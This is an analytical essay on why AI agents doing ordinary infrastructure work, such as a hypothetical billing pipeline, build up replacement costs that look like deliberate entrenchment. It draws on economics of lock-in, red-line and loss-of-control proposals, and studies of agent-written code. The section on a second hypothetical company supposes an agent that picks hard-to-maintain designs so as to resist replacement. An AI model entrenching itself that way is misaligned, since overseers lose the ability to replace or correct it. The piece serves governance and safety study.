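# Why legitimate infrastructure work by AI agents produces lock-in that resembles entrenchment

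## Lock-in, entrenchment and the idea of a reversibility trigger

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, for example by running commands or editing files. Someone can tell an agent to keep a company's invoices going out without spelling out the steps. The agent can read the database, write a program, test it, schedule it to run each night and repair it when it breaks. Companies now use agents to write and maintain code, run data pipelines and connect systems. Much of an organisation's working knowledge can end up in an agent's code and notes instead of with the staff.

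Work like this creates dependence, meaning that people or systems would lose something they need if the agent stopped. Dependence is not a fault in itself, since every hospital depends on its electricity supplier. The problem is the replacement cost, which covers the rebuilding, relearning and recertifying needed to restore the same service without the agent, plus the output lost in the meantime. Lock-in is dependence with a replacement cost so high that users stay even when a better alternative exists.

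Most lock-in is probably incidental, a by-product of work done for other reasons. Deliberate entrenchment is lock-in that an agent creates *because* it makes the agent harder to remove. For example, an agent might choose a complicated design when it would have chosen a simpler one if both had left it equally easy to remove. This definition does not presuppose that the agent has feelings or consciousness.

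Deliberate entrenchment is one form of power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, access or influence, or resisting removal, beyond what the assigned task needs. An agent that requests wider database access because a job fails without it is not seeking power, but one that stores a spare password in case someone revokes the first probably is. Safety researchers worry about power-seeking because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions, so a system could come to seek power even if nobody designed it to.

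### An invented example: the billing agent

A hypothetical company sells data storage to 3,000 business customers. Its finance department asks an agent to replace an ageing billing system. The agent builds a pipeline, a chain of programs that collects each customer's usage, applies the price in that customer's contract, produces the invoice and posts the amount to the accounts. The pipeline works from the first month, and the agent maintains it for two years, adding code each time the sales team signs an unusual contract, a tax rule changes or a bank alters its file format. Billing errors fall. The two employees who understood the old system move to other jobs, and no manager sees a reason to train successors.

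At the end of the second year, a competitor offers a cheaper and better agent. The chief engineer estimates that switching would take nine months, so the company keeps its current agent. Most of that time would be spent finding out why the code does what it does, and the rest running both systems side by side until the auditors accept the new figures.

The company could still switch the agent off this afternoon, but then the invoices would stop. Reversibility therefore means how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo an arrangement *while the needed service continues*. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, similarly define a system of many cooperating agents as reversible if an authorised supervisor can withdraw one of its capabilities, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later restore useful cooperation. Required service must continue throughout, so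 a total shutdown does not qualify. In their example, the supervisor of a delivery network closes a region by withholding routes. The agents learn to reuse old routes and repair broken communication links. Eventually the closure no longer works, and the system has lost its reversibility even though every agent acted within its role.

### Halting on a condition

In a conditional training halt, developers commit in advance to stop training more capable systems if a specified sign of danger appears, and to resume only once a specified remedy is in place. The halt would prevent the billing agent's developer from training a stronger successor, but the existing agent would continue to send invoices.

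The reversibility trigger takes its general form from what AI companies call if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024) describes these in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X (the tripwire), the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if necessary. These commitments are attractive because developers can prepare expensive protections early without slowing their work before the danger is real. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks that follow this pattern.

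Karnofsky proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, namely helping a non-expert make a catastrophic one and helping a state programme develop far more damaging ones. Two concern cyberattacks, one concerns cheap mass persuasion, and the last is the ability to automate AI research. The paper lists power-seeking under protections rather than tripwires. A developer might need a reliable plan for detecting and countering it, though Karnofsky adds that the science of doing so is young.

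Entrenchment would fit this scheme badly. Karnofsky wants each tripwire to be definite enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest practical test of the capability. For example, a tester can ask a model to walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. But the billing company's lock-in took two years of contracts, tax changes and staff turnover to form, and no test of the model before release would have shown it. Karnofsky also looks for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, and lock-in at one billing company falls far below those thresholds.

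A second family of proposals, red lines, prohibits certain behaviours outright. The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. The first meeting, in 2023, recommended red lines that would "mandate immediate termination" of a system and all its copies, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an account from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, named the lines. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers autonomous replication or improvement, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, deception and power-seeking. The power-seeking line reads: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence."

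The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. They banned deception partly to protect the other four red lines, since a system that can mislead regulators about its tendencies could cross any of them unnoticed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, called for early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Together, the three statements supply most of what a conditional halt on power-seeking needs: a forbidden behaviour, a warning level and a forced stop. However, the forced stop terminates the offending system, and extending it to training requires a further argument.

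Part of that argument is that people can correct most failures, but may not be able to correct a system that has secured its own position. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, a governance meeting held in London in December 2025. Experts there warned that once a system can deceive effectively, hide its goals or secure its own persistence, people could quickly lose the chance to intervene. They also discussed thresholds, "yet to be defined", that would trigger automatic restrictions and could justify slowing or stopping development.

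The rest of the argument treats the behaviour as evidence about training. If one model seeks power, the method that trained it is suspect, and developers are likely to use much the same method on the next, stronger model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in this way, from misbehaviour already on record, that present training methods do not yield reliably aligned agents. Their remedy, however, does not depend on observed behaviour. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban every training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and approve and monitor every run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would count chips and computation, so nobody would have to infer a motive. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would also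 forgo beneficial capabilities.

The slowdown proposals of 2026 also concern capability. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called in July for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested placing evaluators inside the companies and agreeing on shared capability checkpoints. The leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the plan within a day. Perez, a law professor, objects that such plans leave open who may stop a system that is already running, and on what evidence.

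### Whether anyone has proposed irreversibility as the condition

A reversibility trigger is a rule that starts an investigation, imposes a restriction or halts training when an AI system becomes too hard to remove. It is a hypothetical policy that combines existing elements, since no prominent published proposal makes irreversibility or entrenchment the condition for halting AI training.

Irreversibility appears throughout this literature as a reason for acting. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 to prevent severe and potentially irreversible harm, though its organisers endorse no particular line. In the call, "irreversible" describes a catastrophe to be avoided, while a reversibility trigger would apply the word to the state of an arrangement between an agent and its users, which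 is far more ordinary.

Some proposals come close to a reversibility trigger. Participants at the Athens Roundtable wanted to keep advanced models from directly controlling power grids, water systems and large financial services, where they would be hard to remove. This would restrict access, but an agent could comply and still become very hard to replace. Han and Boyle would require every proposed update to a multi-agent system to state which of the supervisor's means of control it preserves, replaces or leaves in doubt. That rule covers reversibility in the full sense, but it applies to changes to a system already in use and would not halt training. Existing law also rarely requires stopping. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

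The Beijing red line on power-seeking remains the nearest named condition, but it is hard to apply. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, uses it as the example of a red line that is hard to define, because an agent may gather computing power or faster access to information for a harmless goal that a user set. The article tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that gives the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Suppose the billing agent, in its third month, asks for permission to write directly to the customer database because the nightly export keeps failing. The request meets this definition, even though a competent engineer would do the same. The Beijing wording avoids this result with the word "unduly", but an inspector then has to judge what the task needed, and perhaps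 why the agent asked, to decide what is undue.

Engineers could apply a limit on replacement cost without guessing at motives, because they can estimate the months and money involved. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* recommends three properties for any red line: clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. A limit on replacement cost would do well on clarity but poorly on obvious unacceptability, because plenty of good accounting software would take nine months to replace. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described the same trade-off in red lines on automated research, where a more concrete line is less closely connected to the danger that prompted it. Another interviewee said that a line set too early handicaps useful work, while one set too late is useless when people need it.

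### Loss of control, defined by cost

The way experts now define loss of control gives some official support to the idea that difficulty of removal is itself a warning sign. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, described scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the last condition to require that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible".

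Neither half of the new definition mentions what the system is trying to do, which appears only among the causes. The 2026 edition lists three factors that would allow such a scenario: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity (a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that lead to loss of control) and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. A footnote adds that the chapter concentrates on active loss of control, not the passive kind that comes from over-reliance. The experts plainly had hostile or misaligned behaviour in mind. But an inspector who applied only the definition would measure a cost and could not tell from it whether such behaviour was the cause. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) accordingly splits the "extremely costly" cases into adversarial and accidental ones, and counts overdependence as accidental.

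Other definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists power-seeking as one possible source among several. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared many definitions and found that they differ even on whether control can be regained. They fear that this vagueness will lead people to raise false alarms over events that fall well short of loss of control.

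The billing agent falls well short of the 2026 definition. Its managers can still instruct it, read its code and switch it off, so it does not operate outside anyone's control, and the nine months of engineering needed to undo its work would be a nuisance to one firm. It shares only the definition's second element, the difficulty of going back, and only on a small scale.

A second hypothetical company has the same business but a different agent. A dozen times in the two years, this agent chose a design that only it could easily maintain over a plain one, because that choice would make it harder to replace. The invoices still go out on time, and when the chief engineer asks how long a switch would take, the answer is again nine months. That figure resulted from good work in the first company and from something like a wish to stay in the second. Since the figure is the same, is there anything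 else an observer could use to tell the two companies apart?

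## How replacement cost grows when nobody intends it

The nine months at the first billing company can be explained without assuming that anyone schemed. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how a series of sensible choices can leave people stuck with something they would no longer choose, and most of their explanation also applies to AI agents.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

Some technologies improve as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can lock an economy into one such technology even if it is not the efficient choice. This is a case of path dependence. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which events far in the past, including accidents, can have an important influence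 on the outcome.

Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) describes the mechanism. Technologies A and B compete for a long line of buyers, each of whom chooses once. Half the buyers lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. For a buyer who leans towards B, A is worth a + s·n(A) and B is worth b + s·n(B), where b is larger than a, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the value each earlier adopter adds. This buyer will pick A despite preferring B once A's lead, n(A) − n(B), exceeds (b − a)/s. If b − a is 10 and s is 2, a lead of six is enough. From then on both kinds of buyer choose A, and the lead can only grow. If a few more A-leaning buyers happen to come early, A takes the whole market.

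Arthur assumed that both technologies are open to all and that no owner can manipulate them, so nobody in his model intends the lock-in.

The model describes a market of one-time buyers, whereas the billing company is a single customer that could reconsider every month. Learning by using still carries over, since experience with a technology is used to improve it. An agent that has already coded 200 unusual contracts is the obvious choice for the 201st. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) applies Arthur's reasoning to AI-built software and describes a "software production lock-in", in which an organisation can fit its development knowledge, tests and agent workflows so closely to one AI model that it depends on that model to produce software at all.

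### What holds a single customer

A customer faces a switching cost when they have made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), distinguishes learning costs, which a customer incurs once for each seller, from transactional costs, which recur with every switch. If the billing company replaced its agent and later switched back, its staff might still remember how the old system worked, but the auditors would have to approve the accounts again.

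This kind of lock-in does not always hurt the customer. In the survey's simplest model, two identical sellers compete over two periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing sellers costs the customer s. In the second period the current seller can charge almost c₂ + s, because the rival would lose money charging less than c₂ and the customer would also pay s to switch. Both sellers foresee this profit and compete for it by cutting the first price to c₁ − s. The customer therefore pays c₁ + c₂ in total, the same as if switching were free. Farrell and Klemperer think real markets usually do worse. Switching costs tend to raise prices and keep out large new competitors, and firms probably make their products incompatible too often.

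Evidence shows that switching costs are common. In the 1970s, US federal agencies tended to buy mainframe computers from the vendor they already had, even after a researcher controlled for other reasons to prefer it. Another study found that households behaved as if changing breakfast cereals cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Changing cereals doesn't require rebuilding anything, so a large measured switching cost is weak evidence about what caused it.

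*Transaction Cost Economics*, Oliver Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), explains why replacement cost grows over the course of a relationship. Williamson calls an asset specific if it loses productive value when moved to another use or user. Some assets are specific from the start, but others become so during the contract, as people learn by doing. As a result, a buyer who could choose among many bidders at the outset may find only a few serious ones at renewal. The billing agent's detailed knowledge of 3,000 customer contracts is a specific asset because it is very valuable to one company but almost worthless to any other.

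Williamson adds in a footnote that specificity depends partly on design, since a supplier can often make a product less specific by giving up some performance. Suppose the agent can build the pipeline from standard parts or write custom code that catches more billing errors. If it is told to reduce errors, it will choose the custom code. The finance department would probably agree with that choice, but it still raises the replacement cost.

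Williamson also presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that yields a net gain *after* the costs of putting it in place. The billing company's decision to stay meets this standard. But critics can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to change are unfair. Money already sunk into the old arrangement may be a legitimate obstacle, while predatory behaviour is not. On this view, the company only needs to know how large the replacement cost is to decide whether to switch, but anyone objecting to the agent's conduct also needs to know how that cost arose.

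### The lock-in condition, with numbers

Each of the four parts of replacement cost grows through ordinary work. The amounts below are invented and are based on an assumed rise of $3,000 a month in the billing company's replacement cost.

| Part | What adds to it | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | Each new contract type or bank format needs more code | $600 |
| Relearning | The reasons for each exception pile up, and staff who knew them leave | $1,600 |
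| Recertifying | Auditors have more calculations to check before they accept new figures | $500 |
| Lost output | More invoices are at risk of delay or error during the changeover | $300 |

Users are locked in when the replacement cost exceeds the total advantage of the best alternative over their planning period. Suppose a rival agent would be better by $2,000 a month, counting both price and quality, and the company always plans 24 months ahead. Without discounting, the rival's total advantage is 24 × $2,000 = $48,000. The replacement cost reaches that amount at month 16, so the company gains by switching only before then. By month 24 the cost is $72,000.

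The date depends on the customer as well as the agent. A company that planned 48 months ahead would value the same rival at $96,000 and would remain free to leave until month 32. Lock-in is also a matter of degree, as Farrell and Klemperer point out. At month 20 the replacement cost is $60,000, so a rival better by more than $2,500 a month would still win the business.

Now suppose the second company's deliberately entrenching agent makes its replacement cost grow faster, by $4,500 a month. That company becomes locked in during month 11, five months earlier than the first.

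An inspector who visits in month 20 finds replacement costs of $60,000 and $90,000. Both exceed the lock-in threshold of $48,000, so a trigger set there would fire at both companies. A visit in month 12 would have found only the second company locked in, but that difference lasted only a few months.

The inspector could compare rates of growth instead. But a company that bills in nine countries might easily add $4,500 a month through honest work, because it has more tax rules, currencies and bank formats to handle. The second company's cost could therefore rise 50% faster than the first's, as it does here, without the agent trying to entrench itself. To interpret the rate, the inspector would need to know how fast the cost grows when an agent with no interest in staying does the same task.

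Economists have made the corresponding mistake about firms. Williamson quotes Ronald Coase's complaint that an economist who does not understand a business practice "looks for a monopoly explanation". In the 1960s Williamson was advising the US Justice Department when it challenged the bicycle maker Schwinn for restricting its franchised dealers. He thought the restrictions might simply protect the franchise system. The Supreme Court sided with the government, then effectively reversed itself a decade later.

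### AI also makes it cheaper to leave

The calculation so far assumes that undoing a month of the agent's work always costs the same. But the competitor also has agents, which can rewrite software far faster than people can. On one coding benchmark, the cheapest run that solved at least 60 percent of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). That 39-fold drop is for a benchmark run, and a working product also needs deployment and maintenance.

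Companies report large savings on real migrations as well:

- Google used a language model in 39 migrations over twelve months and cut the time they took by about half, according to a summary in *SDAD* (2026).
- Airbnb needed six weeks to convert a large set of software tests, a job it had estimated at 1.5 years of engineering work. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, an account of the project, the first 75 percent of files took four hours and the last 3 percent took engineers up to a week.
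- Salesforce finished a migration in 13 days instead of 231, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days*.
- The developer of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, expected a rewrite of its 535,496 lines of code to occupy a small team for a year. He used Anthropic's model Fable for the job instead, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* recounts.

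Anthropic attributes the success of such projects partly to "a built-in referee", the suite of tests that many large programs come with. An agent can keep correcting its work until the new version passes, without waiting for a person to judge it. The savings should therefore be smaller where no such tests exist, and an experiment at Bloomberg supports this.

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns to move thousands of internal projects off older tools. A central team used AI to generate 2,333 proposed changes, and the team that owned each project decided whether to accept them. The first campaign replaced a system for building C++ programs. Software could compile and test each change before the owners saw it, and they accepted 34.2 percent. The second campaign changed how Python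 programs were packaged, and a mistake might appear only once the program was in real use. Owners accepted 10.5 percent of those changes and rejected twice as many.

Most proposals in both campaigns received no decision. Corchero and colleagues conclude that making a migration easier to produce "does not lower the cost of *absorbing* it", meaning the owners' work of reviewing, testing and deploying the change. Acceptance rates were low partly because none of these migrations was urgent, and a company with $2,000 a month at stake would try harder. The team estimates that the campaigns still saved well over a thousand person-days.

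A smaller study is closer to the billing agent's work. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026), an agent translated twelve features of a business system for shopping malls from an obsolete programming language into a modern one. It had one attempt at each feature, with no human corrections, and took about five minutes per feature on average. Simple features, such as managing a list of brands, cost $1.66 each and matched 92 percent of the original behaviour. The two most complex features cost $10.28 each and matched only 47 percent. One of them calculates each shop's water and energy use, the kind of figure that goes on an invoice.

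Newer models and a second attempt would surely raise that score. But a billing program that reproduced half of the old behaviour would be useless until someone found the other half, and that search is part of the relearning cost. At ten dollars a feature, writing the code now costs less than relearning what the old program did.

### Which force is stronger

In the billing example, suppose AI only makes rebuilding free. Replacement cost then grows by $2,400 a month, and lock-in arrives after month 20 instead of month 16. If AI also halves the relearning, by reading the old code and explaining it, the growth falls to $1,600 a month and lock-in arrives after month 30. Most of the delay comes from the reduced relearning. Auditors will still want to see both systems produce the same invoices for a while.

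Organisations can also lose the savings from cheaper code by producing more of it. Schieferdecker notes that they may produce more software when it costs less, though nobody yet knows how much more. If free rebuilding led the billing company to accept a quarter more special contracts, and the other three parts grew in proportion, replacement cost would again rise by $3,000 a month and lock-in would again occur in month 16.

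AI is therefore likely to reduce lock-in most where tests capture nearly everything the software must do. Websites may be an example. In *Website migration costs are going to zero*, Buytaert (2026) expects the technical work of moving a site to cost almost nothing within three years. Core banking software is harder to replace. A founder quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* said that leaving a major provider has taken dedicated teams 18 to 24 months or more. The article argues that AI is weakening even this lock-in, and advises customers to work out what leaving would cost before every renewal. But replacement cost will probably keep growing faster than AI can reduce it where staff must recover forgotten reasons or outsiders must approve the result.

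Replacing the agent itself is also difficult, because two models may act differently on the same instructions. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, an analyst at the research firm Gartner says companies are "not even sure what we need to migrate". The software company 6sense keeps tests for its agents so it can check a new model against known results before relying on it. Buytaert predicts that the next lock-in will be the agent's memory, meaning the requirements and past decisions it collects while maintaining a site. A customer who cannot take that memory along will have to rebuild it, even though code now costs less to write.

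## Code that agents write and maintain

The billing agent's first commits, which are saved sets of changes to the codebase, already affected how hard the agent would later be to replace. To add a common function such as user logins, a programmer can write new code or adopt an existing tool. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* that every outside library brings licence terms, security exposure and upkeep. Custom code avoids these, but a successor who already knows the popular tool will have to learn the custom version from scratch.

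### Building or adopting

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended prompts in four new software projects. A typical prompt was "add user authentication", and none named a tool. Custom code was a frequent choice in 12 of the 20 categories. It made up 252 of the 2,073 identifiable choices (12 percent), more than any single product. The agent wrote its own code for 69 percent of feature flags (switches that turn a function on for some users), but chose the payment company Stripe for 91 percent of payment systems. Ong and Vikati also used Claude Code to classify the answers. When they checked 50 of the custom-code labels by hand, about 80 percent were clearly right.

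The study comes from Amplifying, which sells benchmarks and related services to makers of developer tools and so has a commercial reason to stress how much an agent's choices matter to those makers.

Newer models write custom code more often. For *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, Amplifying gave Anthropic's Fable the same prompts as the older Sonnet 4.5. Fable chose custom code in 21.4 percent of 761 choices, up from 11 percent for Sonnet 4.5. The increase was largest for caches, which store recent answers so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. Fable wrote its own cache in 57 percent of cases, while Sonnet 4.5 never did.

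Fable left a note with each of its 16 hand-built caches naming Redis, the standard product, as the eventual replacement. One note read, "the interface is small so it can be swapped for Redis later". An agent trying to make itself hard to remove would be unlikely to leave directions for replacing its work. Across all categories, Fable named a product to move to for 53 of its 163 custom builds. The lack of a named product in the others was not always a sign of concealment, since some things, such as a page's styling, have no obvious product to replace them. Fable also had mundane reasons for some builds, such as writing its own login system because the outside service required an account that only a person could open.

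Opus 4.8, another recent Anthropic model, chose custom code 20.5 percent of the time, so the increase from Sonnet 4.5's 11 percent was not peculiar to Fable. An inspector who had taken Sonnet 4.5's rate as normal would have found Fable suspicious. The habit isn't peculiar to Anthropic either. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) found that Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex had the same favourite in 7 of 12 categories, and that the favourite was custom code in 6 of those 7.

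Nobody yet knows how easily a company can steer this choice. Lulla and colleagues found no controlled experiment on the question and have published a plan for one. They will test, among other things, whether an agent builds less when a project file includes an instruction to prefer existing libraries. They also warn that an agent may install a library without mentioning it in its reply, so the team may not learn that the agent made a choice.

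Amplifying reset the projects after every prompt, so its studies cover only an agent's first move. A forty-line cache with a note attached adds very little replacement work. The billing agent's custom code became hard to replace because the agent kept adding to it for two years.

### Who maintains it afterwards

Two studies of public code count against the claim that only agents can maintain what agents write. If that claim were true, every commit would make a company more dependent on its agent.

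Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular GitHub projects. People made 83 percent of the 1,543 later commits to these files. In their first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as comparable files written by people. Changes to the agents' files were more often meant to add a feature than to fix a bug.

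A file that rarely changes isn't necessarily a good one, though. Sawada and colleagues note that developers may leave a file alone because nobody uses it or because they find it hard to understand. The latter would be an early stage of lock-in, and commit counts can't distinguish it from sound code that needs no repair.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, traced 644,177 lines of code in 215 public repositories. People made 87.7 percent of the commits that later modified agents' code. Rahman and colleagues repeated the count by line and by contribution, over a week, a month and the whole period, and with different rules for recognising an agent. People did most of the work in every count. The agents' share was highest in the first week after a contribution by Devin, an agent to which developers hand whole tasks. In that week, agents made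 30 percent of the follow-up contributions, or 38 percent under a variant of the count.

When agents did modify agent-written code, it was usually their own. Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that changed Devin's code. This may explain why an earlier study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues seemed to show agents doing most of this work. They found that the same agent made about 70 percent of the fixes that followed an agent's contribution, but they counted only verified fixes within 30 days. An agent could make most of these early fixes while people did most of the work overall.

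The choice of measure mattered much more for whether agents' code lasts longer than people's before someone changes it. For agents that developers supervise, mainly GitHub Copilot, nearly every method suggested that it does. For Devin, the answer depended on the method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of their 22 comparisons across projects found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. But lines in the same project tend to change together, often in a single commit. Once the statistics allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 comparisons gave that result, about as many as chance would produce. One contribution also contained 41.7 percent of Devin's lines, so leaving it out could reverse the estimate. Any attempt to use unusually long-lived code as a sign of entrenchment would face the same problem.

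Both studies probably overstate the human share of maintenance. They recognise agents mainly by account names and similar traces, but an engineer can commit an agent's change under their own name. Rahman and colleagues found that Codex's account opened none of Codex's contributions in the first half of 2026, whereas Copilot's account opened 98 percent of Copilot's. Sawada and colleagues left Codex out for this reason. Some of the maintenance counted as human was therefore done by agents under a person's direction, though not necessarily by the agents that wrote the original code.

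The results also come from projects where people were available to maintain the code. Sawada and colleagues drew on repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. Rahman and colleagues required at least two contributors and kept only repositories with contributions from both agents and people. All the agent code dates from before August 2025, when agents were weaker and their users were early adopters. A private company where agents do most of the work would not have qualified for either study. The studies make it likely that competent engineers could maintain the billing company's pipeline, but they don't measure how long those engineers would need before they could change it safely.

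### Whether agent code is harder to build on

Replacement also takes more work if agents leave code that is hard to extend. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether they do by deleting working functions from real projects and asking an agent to rewrite them. The agent then attempted a further task, once on its own version and once on the original human-written version. Both versions passed the project's existing tests, so any difference in the agent's results had to come from something those tests missed.

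Patel and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the model solved fewer follow-on tasks on agent code than on human code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from about 45 percent to 32 percent. The agent's changes to how a function checks its input or handles errors predicted the drops better than standard measures of complexity, which did not explain them. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version carries on with an empty value. In a billing system, a missing price could then produce an invoice for zero instead of an error.

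Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied longer sequences of maintenance tasks in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They rebuilt 100 chains of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the later tasks both from the code the human developers had left and from the code the agent itself had left after the earlier tasks. The comparison covered 1,996 pairs of attempts by five coding systems, each running on two models.

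Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own earlier code than when they built on the developers' code. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third, so the damage seemed to accumulate. When success also required that everything from the earlier tasks still worked, agents succeeded 33.6 percent of the time on the developers' code and 19.6 percent on their own.

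Most of this loss came from the agents' earlier mistakes. In 68 percent of cases, the agent's code was already failing tests from earlier tasks when the new task began. Agents rarely fixed these failures and sometimes built on them. In one project, an agent made a mistake in splitting text into lines, then reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed that too. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

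The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all the earlier tests. In those cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own history than on the developers', which could be chance, but the data rule out a disadvantage of more than about half a point. These cases were probably easier, since the agents had already handled the earlier tasks correctly, but agents attempted the same task in both halves of each pair.

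This seems to conflict with Patel and colleagues, who found that agents' code was harder to build on even though it had passed the existing tests. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues checked every behaviour that the earlier tasks had asked for, using tests the agents never saw, whereas a project's ordinary tests may not check what happens when a value is missing. The tasks also differed. The typical change in Pan and colleagues' chains was only 17 lines, while Patel and colleagues found their largest drop on longer tasks that often involved several files. Patel and colleagues also used older models. On balance, the extra difficulty of building on agent code seems to come mainly from wrong behaviour that nobody has caught, and better tests would remove much of that difficulty.

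Neither team, however, tested whether an agent handles its own code better than a different agent would, and lock-in depends on that comparison. The billing company stays with its current agent because a competitor's might be unable to handle a pipeline that the current one can. The existing results give little reason to expect a large gap. If agents tended to write code that suited only themselves, they should have done clearly better on their own history, but in both experiments they mostly did worse or about the same. These experiments gave the agents no reason to entrench themselves, though, and the chains ended after three tasks.

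### The truck factor

By the end of the second year, the chief engineer at the billing company worries that nobody else knows the code. Software teams have long measured this risk with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose sudden loss would stall a project. The name refers to developers being hit by a truck.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, worked it out from a project's commit history. They gave each developer a degree of authorship for each file:

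DOA = 3.293 + 1.098·FA + 0.164·DL − 0.321·ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the highest score for that file. The method then removes developers one at a time, starting with the one who is an author of the most files, until more than half the files have no author left. The number of developers removed is the truck factor.

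Avelino and colleagues applied this measure to 133 popular GitHub projects and found a truck factor of one or two in 65 percent of them. It was thus normal for projects to depend heavily on one or two contributors long before agents wrote code, usually because those people did most of the work.

Suppose an agent creates a file that then receives eight changes. The result depends on who makes them.

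| Who makes the eight changes | Agent's score | Highest engineer's score | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent makes all eight | 5.70 | none | Agent |
| Agent makes one, seven engineers make one each | 3.89 | 2.79 | Agent |
| Agent makes one, a single engineer makes seven | 3.89 | 4.22 | Agent and engineer |

In the two lower rows, people make seven of the eight changes, or 87.5 percent, almost exactly the share that Rahman and colleagues found. But when seven engineers share that work, the agent is still the file's only author, and removing it would leave the file with none. The truck factor can therefore be one, counting only the agent, even when people do most of the maintenance.

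The formula can also understate or overstate how well engineers know the code. It gives no credit for reading code, so an engineer who carefully reviewed all of the agent's changes would still not count as an author. But an engineer who commits the agent's work under their own name does count as its author, even if they never read it. The truck factor could therefore be high at a company where no employee understands the system.

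A low score also means something different when the author is an agent. The formula's weights come from research on how well human programmers knew their own code, and programmers take that knowledge with them when they leave. Pan and colleagues started their agents afresh for every task, with nothing carried over except the code. A competitor's agent could learn everything such an agent knows about the project by reading the same repository. Replacing the agent should therefore be easier than replacing a human author, unless it keeps notes elsewhere. But the reasons behind a strange piece of code may then not exist anywhere. The billing company's engineers would have to reconstruct them even if they kept their current agent, and without those reasons they have no easy way to judge whether a successor's version is right.

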